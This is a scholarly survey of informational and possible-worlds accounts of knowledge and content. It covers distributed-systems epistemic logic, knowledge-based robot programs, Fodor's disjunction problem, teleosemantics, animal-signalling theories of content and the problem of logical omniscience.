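Computer scientists who studied distributed systems, in which several computers work together by exchanging messages, were using much the same notion of knowledge. In 1986 Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, in *What Can Machines Know?*, gave a general model that covers both robots and networks. It has four basic terms:

- a component's *local state* is its internal state at a given moment
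- a *global state* consists of the state of the environment and the local states of all the components
- a *run* is one complete way the system could evolve, with a global state for each moment 0, 1, 2 and so on
- a *system* is a set of runs

A component knows p at a moment in a run if and only if p is true whenever the component has the same local state as at that moment, in any run of the system.

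This is Hintikka's clause with moments in runs as the possible worlds. But here the arrows connect moments at which the component has the same local state, so one can draw them without first knowing what the component knows. Since having the same local state is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, all the principles of S5 hold. Stalnaker's definition of knowledge has the same form, but with the set of normal worlds in place of the set of runs.

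Joseph Halpern also edited the proceedings of a 1986 conference on reasoning about knowledge and wrote an overview for them. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a review of that volume, Rapaport judges computational readings of possible worlds like this one to be among the clearest and least metaphysically suspect.

### Alice, Bob and the line

An example from Fagin and colleagues shows how the definition works. Alice and Bob are robots joined by a communication line that neither can inspect. Alice may send Bob the message "Hello", which arrives if the line is up. Suppose that messages arrive instantly and that both robots remember what they have sent and received. The system then has four global states.

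| Global state | Line | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | has sent "Hello" | has received "Hello" |
| 2 | up | has sent nothing | has received nothing |
| 3 | down | has sent "Hello" | has received nothing |
| 4 | down | has sent nothing | has received nothing |

Suppose the system is in state 1. Bob has received the message, which happens only in state 1, so he knows that the line is up. Alice's local state is the same in states 1 and 3, so she doesn't know whether the line is up. But she does know that either the line is up and Bob knows it (state 1), or the line is down and Bob doesn't know that it is down (state 3). In state 3, Bob can't tell whether the line is down or Alice sent nothing.

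Fagin and Vardi had shown in earlier work that robots in some systems can never be in this position. Replace "the line is up" with "it is raining in San Francisco". Alice and Bob first observe the weather separately and then talk about it, with every message honest and no forgetting. Could Alice be unsure whether it is raining, and yet know that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and Bob doesn't know that it is dry? The following argument shows that she could not:

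1. Suppose she is in this position and it is dry. Then neither robot knows that it is dry.
2. Bob doesn't know that it is raining either, because it isn't. If he told Alice so, she could rule out the first alternative and conclude that it is dry.
3. But if neither robot's observation ruled out rain, they can't rule it out just by talking to each other.
4. So it can't be dry when Alice is in this position. By the definition, she therefore knows that it is raining, which contradicts the assumption that she was unsure.

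Step 3 holds because the two robots observed the weather independently. If Alice could have made her observation on a rainy day, and Bob could have made his on a rainy day, then they could both have made them on the same rainy day, and their conversation could have gone the same way.

In the line example, the argument fails at step 2 because Bob can't send his message if the line is down. Adding a second line that always carries messages from Bob to Alice fixes this, but then step 3 fails. If the line to Bob is down, he can report that he doesn't know it is up. Alice then learns that it is down, even though neither of them knew whether it was up before she sent her greeting. Whether the greeting arrives depends on whether the line is up, so sending it tests the line.

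Forgetting also makes Alice's position possible when the subject is the weather. Suppose Alice knows that Bob never forgets rain but may forget a dry day. Bob first tells her he knows whether it is raining, and later tells her he doesn't know that it is dry. Either it is raining and he knows it, or it is dry and he may have forgotten.

Fagin and colleagues turned these examples into a theorem with three conditions:

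- no component ever forgets
- the components start by observing the environment independently of one another
- the environment has no effect on what happens after that

In systems that meet all three conditions, every principle of S5 is true, but S5 is incomplete because some other general truths about knowledge don't follow from it. Completeness requires the further axiom that if the components could rule out a state of the environment by pooling their information, at least one of them can already rule it out alone. State 3 in the table violates this axiom. Alice knows that she sent the message and Bob knows that he received nothing, so together they could work out that the line is down, but neither can alone. If one drops any of the three conditions, every combination of knowledge and ignorance that S5 permits is possible in some system, so S5 is complete again.

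The conditions fit idealised sensors that report on an outside world, but not most real machines, because a component that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory. S5 is therefore often the right logic for a machine with a finite number of states. More generally, the result means that one cannot draw the arrows between worlds freely, because the combinations of knowledge possible for Alice and Bob depend on how they get their information as well as on logic.

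### The robot on a track

Designers can also state what a machine should do in terms of what it knows. Brafman, Latombe and colleagues (1997), in *Applications of a logic of knowledge to motion planning under uncertainty*, used the logic of knowledge to study when a robot with inexact movements and sensors should stop. Gammie (2025), in *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments*, presents a simple case from a 1995 textbook. A robot starts at position 0 on a track, and at each moment the environment either pushes it one step to the right or leaves it in place. Its sensor reports its position with an error of at most one. The robot's only action is to halt permanently, and it has to do so at position 2, 3 or 4. Its instructions are to halt if it knows it is in this goal region and otherwise to do nothing.

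A robot can't execute these instructions directly, so a programmer has to find a rule about sensor readings that has the same effect. That rule is to halt exactly when the reading is at least 3. A reading of 3 means the robot is at 2, 3 or 4, so it knows it is in the goal region. A reading of 2 isn't enough, because it could occur at position 1. A reading of 4 is harder to justify, because the sensor can also give it at position 5, which is outside the goal region.

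The robot's program keeps it from ever reaching position 5. To get there, the robot would have to pass through position 4 without halting. But at position 4 the sensor reads 3, 4 or 5, and the program halts the robot at any of these readings. A reading of 4 therefore means that the robot is at 3 or 4.

The result would be different if the robot halted only when the reading was exactly 3.

| Reading | Positions the sensor allows | Positions possible if it halts at 3 or more | Positions possible if it halts only at 3 |
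|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 4, 5, 6 |

With the second program, the robot can pass through position 4 on a reading of 4 or 5 and end up at position 5. A reading of 4 then no longer guarantees that the robot is in the goal region. So two robots with identical sensors can get the same reading at the same position, yet only one of them knows that it has arrived. The information a state carries depends partly on what the machine does in that state.

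If the robot's local state consists only of its current reading, the second program also obeys the instructions. It halts the robot only at a reading of 3, which is the only reading at which the robot knows that it has arrived. Brafman and colleagues found that instructions of this kind can have more than one correct implementation. The second program is worse because it can carry the robot past the goal for good.

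A clock removes the ambiguity, because the robot then compares only situations that could arise at the same time. It cannot be at position 5 at time 0. If it cannot be at 5 at a given time, the robot knows from any reading of 3 or more at that time that it has arrived, and it halts. It always gets such a reading at position 4, so it cannot be at 5 one moment later. It therefore never reaches 5, and only the first program obeys the instructions. Gammie requires the agents to be able to tell the time because this guarantees an essentially unique implementation. He devised an algorithm that finds such implementations, had a computer check the proof that it is correct, and used it to derive the robot's program automatically.

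Some instructions have no implementation. *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2016) describes two people who must each bring either wine or cheese to a picnic and cannot talk beforehand. Each is instructed to bring cheese if they know that there will be wine, and wine otherwise. Under the definition, they know everything that follows from the programs they are both running. If those programs lead to wine at the picnic, both people know it and bring cheese, so there is no wine. If the programs lead to no wine, neither person knows that there will be wine, so both bring it.

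Huang and van der Meyden point out that the difficulty arises because knowledge determines actions, which in turn affect knowledge. Even deciding whether a set of instructions has an implementation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Who chooses the runs

What a component knows depends on which runs the designer includes in the system. Suppose she leaves the robot unchanged but adds runs in which the environment sometimes pushes it two steps at once. The robot could then get a reading of 2 at position 3, move straight to position 5, and get a reading of 4 there. It therefore can no longer know from a reading of 4 that it has arrived, even when it is at position 3 and has not been pushed two steps.

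The designer's list must include every run that can really happen. If she leaves out the two-step push and it happens, the robot may halt at position 5 while her model implies that it knows it is in the goal region. The definition guarantees that whatever a component knows is true, but only if the actual course of events is one of the runs.

Like the engineer with Dretske's voltmeter, she has to leave some possibilities out, or the robot would never know where it was. Suppes's point about measurement errors applies here too, because errors that follow a bell curve would leave every position possible at every reading. Rosenschein and Michal Irani developed a probabilistic version of situated automata for machines whose states correlate imperfectly with their surroundings, but it still needs a set of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

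The designer's choice thus serves the same purpose as Dretske's channel conditions and Stalnaker's normal worlds, with the advantage of being explicit. Two engineers who disagree about whether the robot knows where it is can look for the run that one of them includes and the other leaves out. But they can't tell from the definition which of them is right, so the account still depends on the observer's point of view.

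### Puddles that know it has rained

The definition is also far too broad as an account of what knowledge is. If puddles form in Ana's street only when it rains, then by this definition a puddle there knows that it has rained. Likewise, a brick with just one local state knows every proposition that is true at all moments of all runs, including every truth of logic.

McCarthy could exclude the brick because it does nothing that a belief would help to explain, but the correlational definition doesn't require a belief to help explain what a thing does. McCarthy's example of a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut shows the difference most clearly. He wanted to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone repair it. He felt that he needed an excuse, which he found in the distinction between a broken control system and a mere collection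 of parts. Under the correlational definition he would need no excuse, because the thermostat's states still vary with the temperature and it doesn't matter whether they have any effect, but this treats the thermostat exactly like the puddle.

Fagin and colleagues reply that their notion of knowledge is external. The designer uses it to reason about the system from outside, and a component can't answer questions from what it knows in this sense. They give the same reply to philosophers who reject S5 because people don't know everything that follows from what they know and don't always know what they don't know. Those objections apply to a knower who has to work things out, but here the designer does all the reasoning.

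This notion of knowledge is useful to designers because it lets them prove that an instruction is safe before anyone chooses a sensor. If the robot is instructed to halt when it knows it has arrived, it can never stop in the wrong place, whatever its sensor is like, because anything it knows is true. With an exact sensor, the robot halts at a reading of 2, and with a sensor that can be wrong by one, it halts at 3 or more. Huang and van der Meyden list other applications, such as sending messages reliably and getting computers to agree when some of them fail. In one case, researchers analysed a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent and found a situation in which the protocol failed to act on knowledge it had.

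The reply defends the method well, and the puddle is no longer an objection, since nobody has to design one. But if the reply is accepted, the definition can no longer be offered as an explanation of what knowing is. According to Rapaport, Halpern thought it unclear whether the model was appropriate for human reasoning. The definition does link an internal state precisely to a set of worlds without assuming that the system is rational, which no interpretivist had done, but the link holds only for a given set of runs.

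This framework also can't do everything McCarthy wanted. When he looked for the fault in his heating, he considered whether a thermostat had a false belief, but in this framework a component can't know anything false, and there is no separate account of belief. Suppose a faulty thermostat is sometimes in its "too cold" state when the room is warm. The system must then include runs in which that happens, so the state never carries the information that the room is too cold, even when the room is freezing.

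## 1984 to the 2020s: how a state that carries information can be false

McCarthy's faulty thermostat is a simple case of a problem for every informational account. On Dretske's definition, information is always true, yet Ana can believe that it is raining when it isn't. Brandl observes in *Intentionality, Information, and Experience* that the definition suits verbs such as "perceive", "remember" and "know". Nobody can remember locking a door that she left open. But people sometimes misperceive or misremember, and they still have thoughts about the world when they do. An informational account therefore has to explain misrepresentation, in which a state has false content and so cannot carry that content as information.

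Allowing information to be false, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel did, doesn't explain how a brain state can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a caterer whose event will have exactly 200 guests. "There will be 201 guests" is false, but in an ordinary sense it is more informative than the true sentence "There will be between 100 and 200 guests". Both sentences have content because English speakers gave it to them, but nobody has assigned content to the states of Ana's brain.

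### Dogs and foxes

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" (1984), a paper named after the university where Stampe and Dretske worked. Suppose that seeing a dog puts Ana in a certain brain state, D, and that a distant fox in poor light puts her in D as well. We would like to say that D means "dog" and that she has mistaken the fox for a dog. But if D is about whatever causes it, then D means "dog or fox in poor light", and her belief is true. One can redescribe any mistake in this way, so a theory that can't exclude such contents makes error impossible. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

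The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives other unwanted causes besides foxes, such as hallucinogens, electrodes in the brain, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" A dog affects Ana's brain only through an image on her retina, so a theory must also explain why D is about the dog and not the image. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

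Stampe and Stalnaker held that a state's content depends only on what causes it under normal or optimal conditions, and that the state keeps this content when conditions are bad. Fodor asked why the content should stay the same. If only dogs cause D in good light, and both dogs and foxes cause it in poor light, one could say that D means "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in poor light. Ana would then be right every time. The restriction also doesn't rule out the retinal image as what D means, because the image is there in good light too.

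### What Ana learned

Dretske answered in 1981 that Ana's state D gets its content while her parents are teaching her to recognise dogs, as in the case of the child who learns to recognise birds. After that, D means "dog" whatever causes it.

Fodor objected that learning has no principled end point. Children use a word rightly and wrongly for a long time before they settle on the correct use, and adults keep learning. His other objection applies even if learning ends on a definite day. Suppose Ana sees her first distant fox the day after, and it puts her in D. It would also have put her in D if she had seen it a day earlier, while she was still learning. So what she had learned by then fits "dog or fox" as well as "dog".

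Her parents would presumably have corrected her, but only because they meant to teach her about dogs, so the content of D would come from what her parents were thinking. Dretske could say instead that no foxes were around during the lessons, so D did carry the information that a dog was there. But this makes the content of D depend on treating foxes as an irrelevant possibility, and he had already conceded that deciding which possibilities are irrelevant is partly pragmatic.

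On this account, unlearned states also have no content. One of Dennett's examples is a newly hatched cuckoo, which looks for other eggs in the nest and tries to roll them over the edge. Dretske accepted this consequence and told Dennett he did not think there were any innate beliefs.

### Fodor's own proposal

Fodor's alternative, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, needs no period of learning. Foxes put Ana in D only because dogs do. If dogs lost this effect on her, foxes would lose it too, but if she learned to tell foxes apart at any distance, dogs would still put her in D. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. On his theory, D means "dog" if three conditions hold:

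- it is a law that dogs cause D
- whenever anything else causes D, its doing so depends on dogs' causing D, and the dependence doesn't run the other way
- the dependence holds at one time, so that breaking the connection with dogs would break the others at once

The last condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food already did, but salivating isn't a thought about food. The bell's effect depended on food during training, but past dependence isn't enough for Fodor.

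The theory gives the right result for foxes and for the question about Fido, but it has more trouble with electrodes. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argued in 1994 that a well-placed electrode would put Ana in D whether or not dogs did. The same is true of almost any brain state, so the second condition would hardly ever hold.

The retinal image is also a problem for Fodor's theory. Suppose for simplicity that dogs cause D through only one kind of image. If dogs began to look different, they would stop causing D, but the image would still cause it. If the image stopped causing D, dogs would too. By Fodor's conditions, D is then about the image. In reality, dogs cause D through many sights and sounds, and they would still cause it if any one of these lost its effect. No single connection is then basic, so the theory may give D no content at all.

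Fodor also has to explain why the effect of foxes on Ana's neurons should depend on the effect of dogs. He can't explain it by saying that D means "dog" and that she takes the fox for one, because he wanted the dependence to explain the meaning. Slater's dissertation on Dretske and Fodor, *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that neither Dretske's appeal to learning nor Fodor's appeal to dependence achieves what its author hoped for.

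### What a state is for

Another approach starts from the fact that things can fail to do what they are for. The height of a column of mercury depends on both air pressure and temperature, and people can use the same tube to measure either. It counts as a thermometer when its function is to measure temperature. Feser (2010) describes how Dretske applied this idea to a doorbell. If a short circuit makes the bell ring, the ringing doesn't carry the information that someone is at the door. It still means that someone is there in a functional sense, because the bell's function is to ring when someone presses the button. In that sense, the ringing is false.

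People gave the doorbell its function, so Dretske needed functions that don't come from anyone's purposes. Natural selection seems to provide them. Suppose some rabbits inherit neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs find these rabbits less often, so the rabbits leave more offspring and the neurons spread through the population. The neurons then have the function of detecting dogs, so when a stuffed dog sets them off, they misrepresent it as a real one.

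Ruth Millikan (1984) emphasizes the use of a signal and distinguishes its producer from its consumer. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates the distinction with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. Each call is true when that response would help them survive, so the first is about leopards, the second about eagles and the third about snakes. A call could have this content even if it was usually a false alarm. Millikan therefore offers function as a replacement for information, while Dretske uses function to select one of the many things a state carries information about.

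Dretske himself showed that a state's function may do little to settle whether the state misrepresents anything. Some marine bacteria contain magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. Those in the northern hemisphere swim towards magnetic north, which takes them down and away from oxygen-rich surface water, which would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet over the water, the bacteria swim up and die. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, they have misrepresented where it is. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they have done so correctly, and the bacteria were just unlucky that the field no longer led to safety.

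The history of the species fits both descriptions. The ancestors survived because they followed the field and because the field led to safe water. On a possible-worlds account, the two descriptions give different contents. One is the set of worlds where safe water lies in a certain direction, and the other is the set where the field points that way. The bar magnet puts the bacteria in a world that belongs only to the second set.

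Millikan's rule favours safe water, since that is what makes the swimming useful. For the rabbits, it similarly favours real dogs over things that look like dogs. Fodor had objected that selection for detecting one is equally selection for detecting the other, and Millikan and Karen Neander replied that only real dogs eat rabbits. But Nicholas Agar pointed out that the best explanation of the rabbits' success may then be that they detect predators with certain characteristics, in which case the content no longer includes being a dog. The benefit to the user therefore rules out some possible contents but does not always leave only one.

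Dretske returned to learning to further reduce the indeterminacy in what a state represents. If an animal keeps learning new signs of a predator, its state has no fixed list of sights and sounds to indicate, but it continues to indicate the predator. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he added that learning gives an inner state control over a movement because of what the state indicates, and that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating it. The argument about new signs is a good answer to the claim that the state is about a retinal image. It does less to exclude "dog or fox", because an animal could keep learning new signs of both. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, though in ways that suggest a better theory.

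Two kinds of error, deception and error that never stops, don't look like malfunctions. Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, points out that an animal may send a false signal because doing so benefits it or its relatives, without anything in the animal having gone wrong. It could also turn out that nothing in the world has the colours that people's experiences represent, in which case those experiences are always wrong. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all have difficulty allowing for such constant error. If Ana's experience of red has always misled her in the same way, there was no training period in which it carried the right information and no correct use for the mistakes to depend on.

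### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett thought that this search for the one true content of a state was misguided. In 1987 he described an American vending machine that goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Some metal slugs also put it in Q. Going into Q for a slug is a mistake because the people who built and use the machine want it to detect quarters. Its mechanism alone doesn't determine whether Q means "quarter" or "quarter or slug".

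Now suppose someone ships the machine, with its mechanism unchanged, to Panama. The quarter-balboas minted there between 1966 and 1984 came from the same metal stock as US quarters, and a standard machine can't distinguish the two coins. In Panama, accepting a balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it would accept balboas, Dennett thinks its first acceptance there is correct. If the machine arrived by accident, that first acceptance means nothing, although someone may soon find a use for the machine.

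Fodor and Dretske could accept all of this, since they held that machines of this kind have only the meaning people give them, while human thoughts are different. Dennett rejected that distinction with another story. Suppose you have yourself frozen until the year 2401 and build a robot to carry your capsule to safety and find energy for it. The robot would have to make plans, recognise dangers and perhaps bargain with other robots. Dennett argued that if its states have only borrowed meaning because it exists to protect you, then so do yours, because human bodies evolved to preserve genes. Natural selection had no intentions about what any state was for, so where more than one account of a state's function has good support, as with the bacteria, Dennett concluded that there is no further fact about what the state means.

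Dennett also thought Dretske was too cautious about content. Many animals have special circuits that respond to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Before there were buildings, almost the only things that looked symmetrical in this way were other animals facing the viewer, so Valentino Braitenberg suggested that the circuits signal, roughly, that something is looking at the animal. Dennett prefers this reading to the more cautious one, that the circuits indicate symmetry on the retina, because it explains why the circuits exist. On Braitenberg's reading, the circuits give a false alarm when an animal sees a symmetrical church front.

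Dretske replied that a robot could acquire meaning of its own, but only by learning, as an animal does, and not simply by being built. This answers the claim that all artefacts are alike, but it leaves the difficulty of saying exactly what a learner has learned.

Dennett gives a good argument that function leaves some contents unsettled, but a weaker one for interpretivism. Whether the franchise chose the machine for its ability to accept balboas is a historical fact, even if nobody ever interprets the machine. The same is true of which ancestors survived and what killed the others. Someone who explains content by function can accept that the bacterium's state is indeterminate between two sets of worlds and still hold that its history rules out most other sets without an interpreter.

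### An alarm that is usually wrong

Another group of theorists went back to probability and dropped Dretske's demand that it be 1. The effect of doing so is easiest to see with an alarm call. Suppose that a predator is near on 10% of occasions, and that the monkeys on watch call on 90% of those occasions and on 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 occasions:

- a predator is near on 100, and there is a call on 90 of them
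- no predator is near on 900, and there is a call on 180 of them

A predator is present for 90 of the 270 calls, so the probability of a predator given a call is one third. The call raises that probability from 1/10 to 1/3, a change of log₂(10/3), or about 1.74 bits. It lowers the probability that there is no predator from 9/10 to 2/3, a change of log₂(20/27), or about −0.43 bits. So the call is evidence of a predator, even though, given the call, the absence of a predator is still twice as likely as its presence.

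On Dretske's definition, the call carries no information about predators. Marius Usher proposed in 2001 that a state is about whatever has the strongest statistical link with it, measured by how much each raises the other's probability. By this test the call is about predators, so 180 of the 270 calls are false. Choosing the content with the highest probability given the call would instead make the call mean "no predator".

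Brian Skyrms took the call's informational content to be the whole list of changes, here ⟨1.74, −0.43⟩. His book *Signals* (2010) builds on Lewis's early models of communication, in which a sender and a receiver choose signals and responses that suit them both. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Skyrms had already shown that natural selection can establish such signals in creatures much simpler than people. For Skyrms, a proposition is a special case of informational content. If a signal reduces the probability of some states to zero, its propositional content is that one of the remaining states obtains. For example, a signal might have the content ⟨1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞⟩ for eagle, leopard, snake and no predator, where −∞ marks a state the signal rules out. Its propositional content is "eagle or leopard".

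| Rule for choosing the content | Predator | No predator | Content of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske: probability of 1 given the call | 1/3 | 2/3 | neither |
| Highest probability given the call | 1/3 | 2/3 | "no predator" |
| Probability rises | from 1/10 to 1/3 | from 9/10 to 2/3 | "predator" |
| Usher: strongest link, in bits | 1.74 | −0.43 | "predator" |
| Skyrms: every state the call doesn't rule out | possible | possible | "predator or no predator" |

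Other accounts include every state in a signal's content. In 2015 Scarantino proposed that the content combines the support the signal adds for each state with the total support that state then has. On this view, the call's content is that a predator is 1.74 bits more probable than before and has a probability of one third, together with the corresponding figures for no predator. Alistair Isaac argued in 2019 that a list of changes like Skyrms's was already implicit in Shannon's theory, which was therefore about content all along. These proposals describe the call accurately, but if the list is the whole content, a call given when no predator is near isn't false, because it still changes the probabilities by the amounts that calls of this kind do. The hearers are unlucky, but counting the call as mistaken would require a further rule.

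Skyrms's propositions run into the original problem. Birch argues that for a signal to have the false content that there is a predator, it must rule out the absence of a predator, which means that nobody ever sends it when there is none. But for that content to be false, someone must send it when there is none. These conditions contradict each other, so no signal ever has a false content on this account. If the monkeys never gave a false alarm, their call would have the content ⟨3.32, −∞⟩ and would mean "predator". Even a steady rate of one false alarm in a thousand would reduce its content to "predator or no predator". One might escape the strict contradiction by saying that an event with a long-run frequency of zero can still happen occasionally, but this would not help with real alarm calls, because false ones are too common for their long-run frequency to be zero.

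### Replies to Birch

In his own repair, Birch returns to Stampe's idea that a signal's content depends on the information it would carry under better conditions, and he uses evolutionary game theory to specify those conditions. A separating equilibrium is a stable state of a population in which each state of the world has its own signal. On his proposal, a signal's propositional content is what the signal would rule out at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's present state.

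The monkeys have two such equilibria, if both are stable. In one, they call exactly when a predator is near, and in the other, they call exactly when none is, so silence is the warning. To reach the first, they would have to change what they do on 10% of the occasions with a predator and 20% of those without one. To reach the second, they would have to change on 90% and 80%. The first is much nearer to what they actually do, so the call means "predator" and is false when no predator is near.

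Birch can also account for deception. He applies his proposal to a model in which one animal, either healthy or needy, can signal for a relative to share its water. Signalling does the sender some harm, but even a healthy animal can gain by it overall. A healthy animal's signal is false because only needy animals would send it at the nearest separating equilibrium, even though the sender is not malfunctioning. But "nearest" could mean the smallest change in behaviour, the shortest time to get there or the smallest change to what the animals gain and lose. Where these measures pick out different equilibria, Birch is inclined to say there is no fact about which is nearest.

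The modeller also has to decide which states of the world to include, and Birch acknowledges that this is difficult outside simple models. For example, vervets sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. Such a call can be false if the model treats leopards and cheetahs as separate states, but it is true if the model has a single state for large cats. The modeller's choice is much like the designer's choice of runs for a robot, except that a biologist can look for evidence that the monkeys respond differently to the two cats.

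Nicholas Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao replied by going back to explaining content by how a signal is used. They define a signal's functional content by how much each state of the world helps to keep senders and receivers using the signal as they do. Suppose that fleeing uses 1 unit of a monkey's energy and that staying put when a predator is near loses it 5 units on average. Over the 270 calls, a monkey that always flees uses 270 units, while one that ignores the calls loses 450. The monkeys therefore do well to keep fleeing, although two thirds of the calls are false alarms. The whole advantage comes from the 90 occasions with a predator, so the functional content is "predator". Skyrms returned to the question with Jeffrey Barrett in *Propositional content in signals* (2019), which starts from the view that human language is a sophisticated kind of animal signalling and arises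 by natural processes.

A more general result also suggests that a theory needs something like use. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined eight rules that fix a state's content from probabilities and causes alone, including versions of Dretske's and Usher's, and 240 combinations of the eight. Some of the rules can solve the disjunction problem and one can solve the distality problem, but no rule or combination solves both.

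Suppose leopards and cheetahs are equally common, and monkeys give their leopard call at 90% of leopards and 30% of cheetahs, or 60% of the two combined. A rule that selects whatever is most likely to produce the call as its meaning then selects "leopard" (90%) over "leopard or cheetah" (60%), so a call at a cheetah counts as a mistake. But leopards cause the call by way of an image on the monkey's retina. The chance of a call given a leopard is an average of the chance with the image and the lower chance without it, so it can't be higher than the chance given the image. The rule therefore never selects the leopard over the image.

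If a call means whatever is most probable given the call, it can mean a leopard rather than an image of one, because a leopard can produce many different images and each may be less probable than the leopard. But this rule can't exclude "leopard or cheetah", which is always at least as probable as "leopard". Roche and Sober don't conclude that every purely probabilistic theory must fail. Functional content avoids both difficulties here, since a leopard makes climbing a tree worthwhile and an image of one doesn't. However, functional content depends on the monkeys' needs as well as on probabilities.

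### Credences

Most informational accounts treat belief as something one either has or lacks. The alarm call example suggests that this is too coarse, because a sensible monkey should neither believe that there is a predator nor dismiss the possibility. Jacinto's 2020 talk, *An Externalist Conception of Subjective Degrees of Belief*, extended the informational account to credences. *Information, credences and epistemic normativity* also bases an account of credences on a generalised version of Dretske's notion of carrying information. It notes that hardly anyone had attempted this, apart from a different view that Tang discussed in 2014 and found inadequate.

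On a simple version of the idea, a state is a credence of one third in p if, under suitable conditions, an animal is in that state only when the probability of p is one third. The state that the alarm call produces in an experienced monkey would then be a credence of one third that a predator is near, and we would no longer have to choose between "predator" and "no predator" as its content.

Credences aren't true or false, but they can be too high or too low. If most of the predators die out, so that one is near on only 1% of occasions, and the monkeys on watch call as before, the probability of a predator given a call falls to about 4%. A monkey that still reacts as it used to has a credence of one third, which is much too high. But this is a mistake only if the content of its state depends on frequencies from the years when predators were common. If the content depended on present frequencies,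 the same state would be a credence of 4%, which would be correct.

Jacinto also applied the account to norms, such as that one should believe only what is true, or only what one knows, and considered their counterparts for credences. He said that parts of the account were probably idealised and needed to become more realistic.

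## 1975 to the 2020s: why sets of worlds make every believer a perfect logician

Replacing beliefs with credences doesn't help with the other hard problem for these accounts, logical omniscience. The believers they describe never overlook a consequence of what they believe. Suppose a machine at the door of a warehouse counts the crates that go in, and its register now stores the number 8,051. Ana wants to know whether she can lay the crates out in a full rectangle with more than one row. She can, because 8,051 = 83 × 97, and she will discover this after 23 divisions if she tries the prime numbers in order. The machine can only add one to its total, so it will never find the factors. Yet both the possible-worlds account and the informational account imply that the machine knew them as soon as the last crate went in.

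### 8,051 crates

Let B be Ana's belief state. Since she believes every proposition that B lies wholly inside, four things follow.

- **Implication:** if B lies inside p, and p lies inside q, then B lies inside q. So she believes everything that follows from any of her beliefs.
- **Conjunction:** if B lies inside p and also inside q, it lies inside their overlap. So she combines all her beliefs, however many there are.
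- **Equivalence:** if p and q are true in the same worlds, they are the same set, so believing one is believing the other.
- **Necessary truths:** a necessary truth is true in every world, so it is the set of all worlds, and B lies inside that set whatever B is.

The worlds where there are 8,051 crates are exactly the worlds where there are 83 × 97 crates, so on this view nobody can believe there are 8,051 crates without believing there are 83 × 97. Since "8,051 = 83 × 97" is true in every world, everyone believes it, including people who have never heard of multiplication.

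*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) examines how implication, equivalence and necessary truths cause problems for a logic of ignorance. The problem is clearest with necessary truths. If being ignorant about p means knowing neither p nor its negation, then nobody is ignorant about any truth of arithmetic in the sets-of-worlds model, because the model implies that everyone knows every necessary truth.

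Theories based on information give a similar result for the machine. In every run in which the register reads 8,051, there are 83 × 97 crates, so by the computer scientists' definition the machine knows that there are. By Dretske's definition, the reading also carries this information, because the probability that there are 83 × 97 crates was below 1 before the count and is 1 given the reading. But "8,051 = 83 × 97" already had a probability of 1 before the count, so no signal can carry the information that it is true. Ana therefore doesn't receive this information when she works through the divisions or when a calculator shows her the factors, although she plainly learns something. Dretske's theory of knowledge leaves out necessary truths for this reason, so it doesn't explain mathematical knowledge.

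Credences don't help, because the set of all worlds always has a probability of 1. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) uses a story to show how badly this fits real decisions. Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, Watson has never thought about the problem, and Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Watson should obviously look at the note. But under standard decision theory, he is already certain of the answer, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

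An engineer can accept this kind of omniscience in a machine because she does all the reasoning herself, but it is much harder to accept in a theory of what Watson or Ana believes.

### Worlds in which 8,051 is prime

Hintikka's own remedy, proposed in 1975, was to add impossible worlds. If Ana's belief state includes a world in which 8,051 is prime, then 8,051 = 83 × 97 isn't true in every world in that state, so she doesn't believe the equation. Hintikka wanted to add only worlds that would look possible to someone with limited reasoning ability. He took a model of them from the logician Veikko Rantala, who compared exploring a world to drawing balls from an urn. In an impossible world the contents of the urn may change between draws, but someone who makes only a few draws won't notice. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago defend impossible worlds in their book *Impossible Worlds* (2019).

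The difficulty is to decide which impossible worlds to admit. If every list of sentences counts as a world, Ana could believe that it is sunny and windy without believing that it is sunny, and no belief would ever lead to another. So one would like to admit worlds with hidden contradictions and exclude those with obvious ones. Elga and Rayo show why this is so hard, using credences in sentences. Say that Ana respects an entailment from A to B if her credence in A is no higher than her credence in B. If she respects every step in a chain from A₁ to Aₙ, then

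credence in A₁ ≤ credence in A₂ ≤ … ≤ credence in Aₙ,

so she also respects the entailment from A₁ straight to Aₙ. But many long proofs consist entirely of obvious steps. Anyone who respects all the obvious entailments therefore respects many that are far from obvious.

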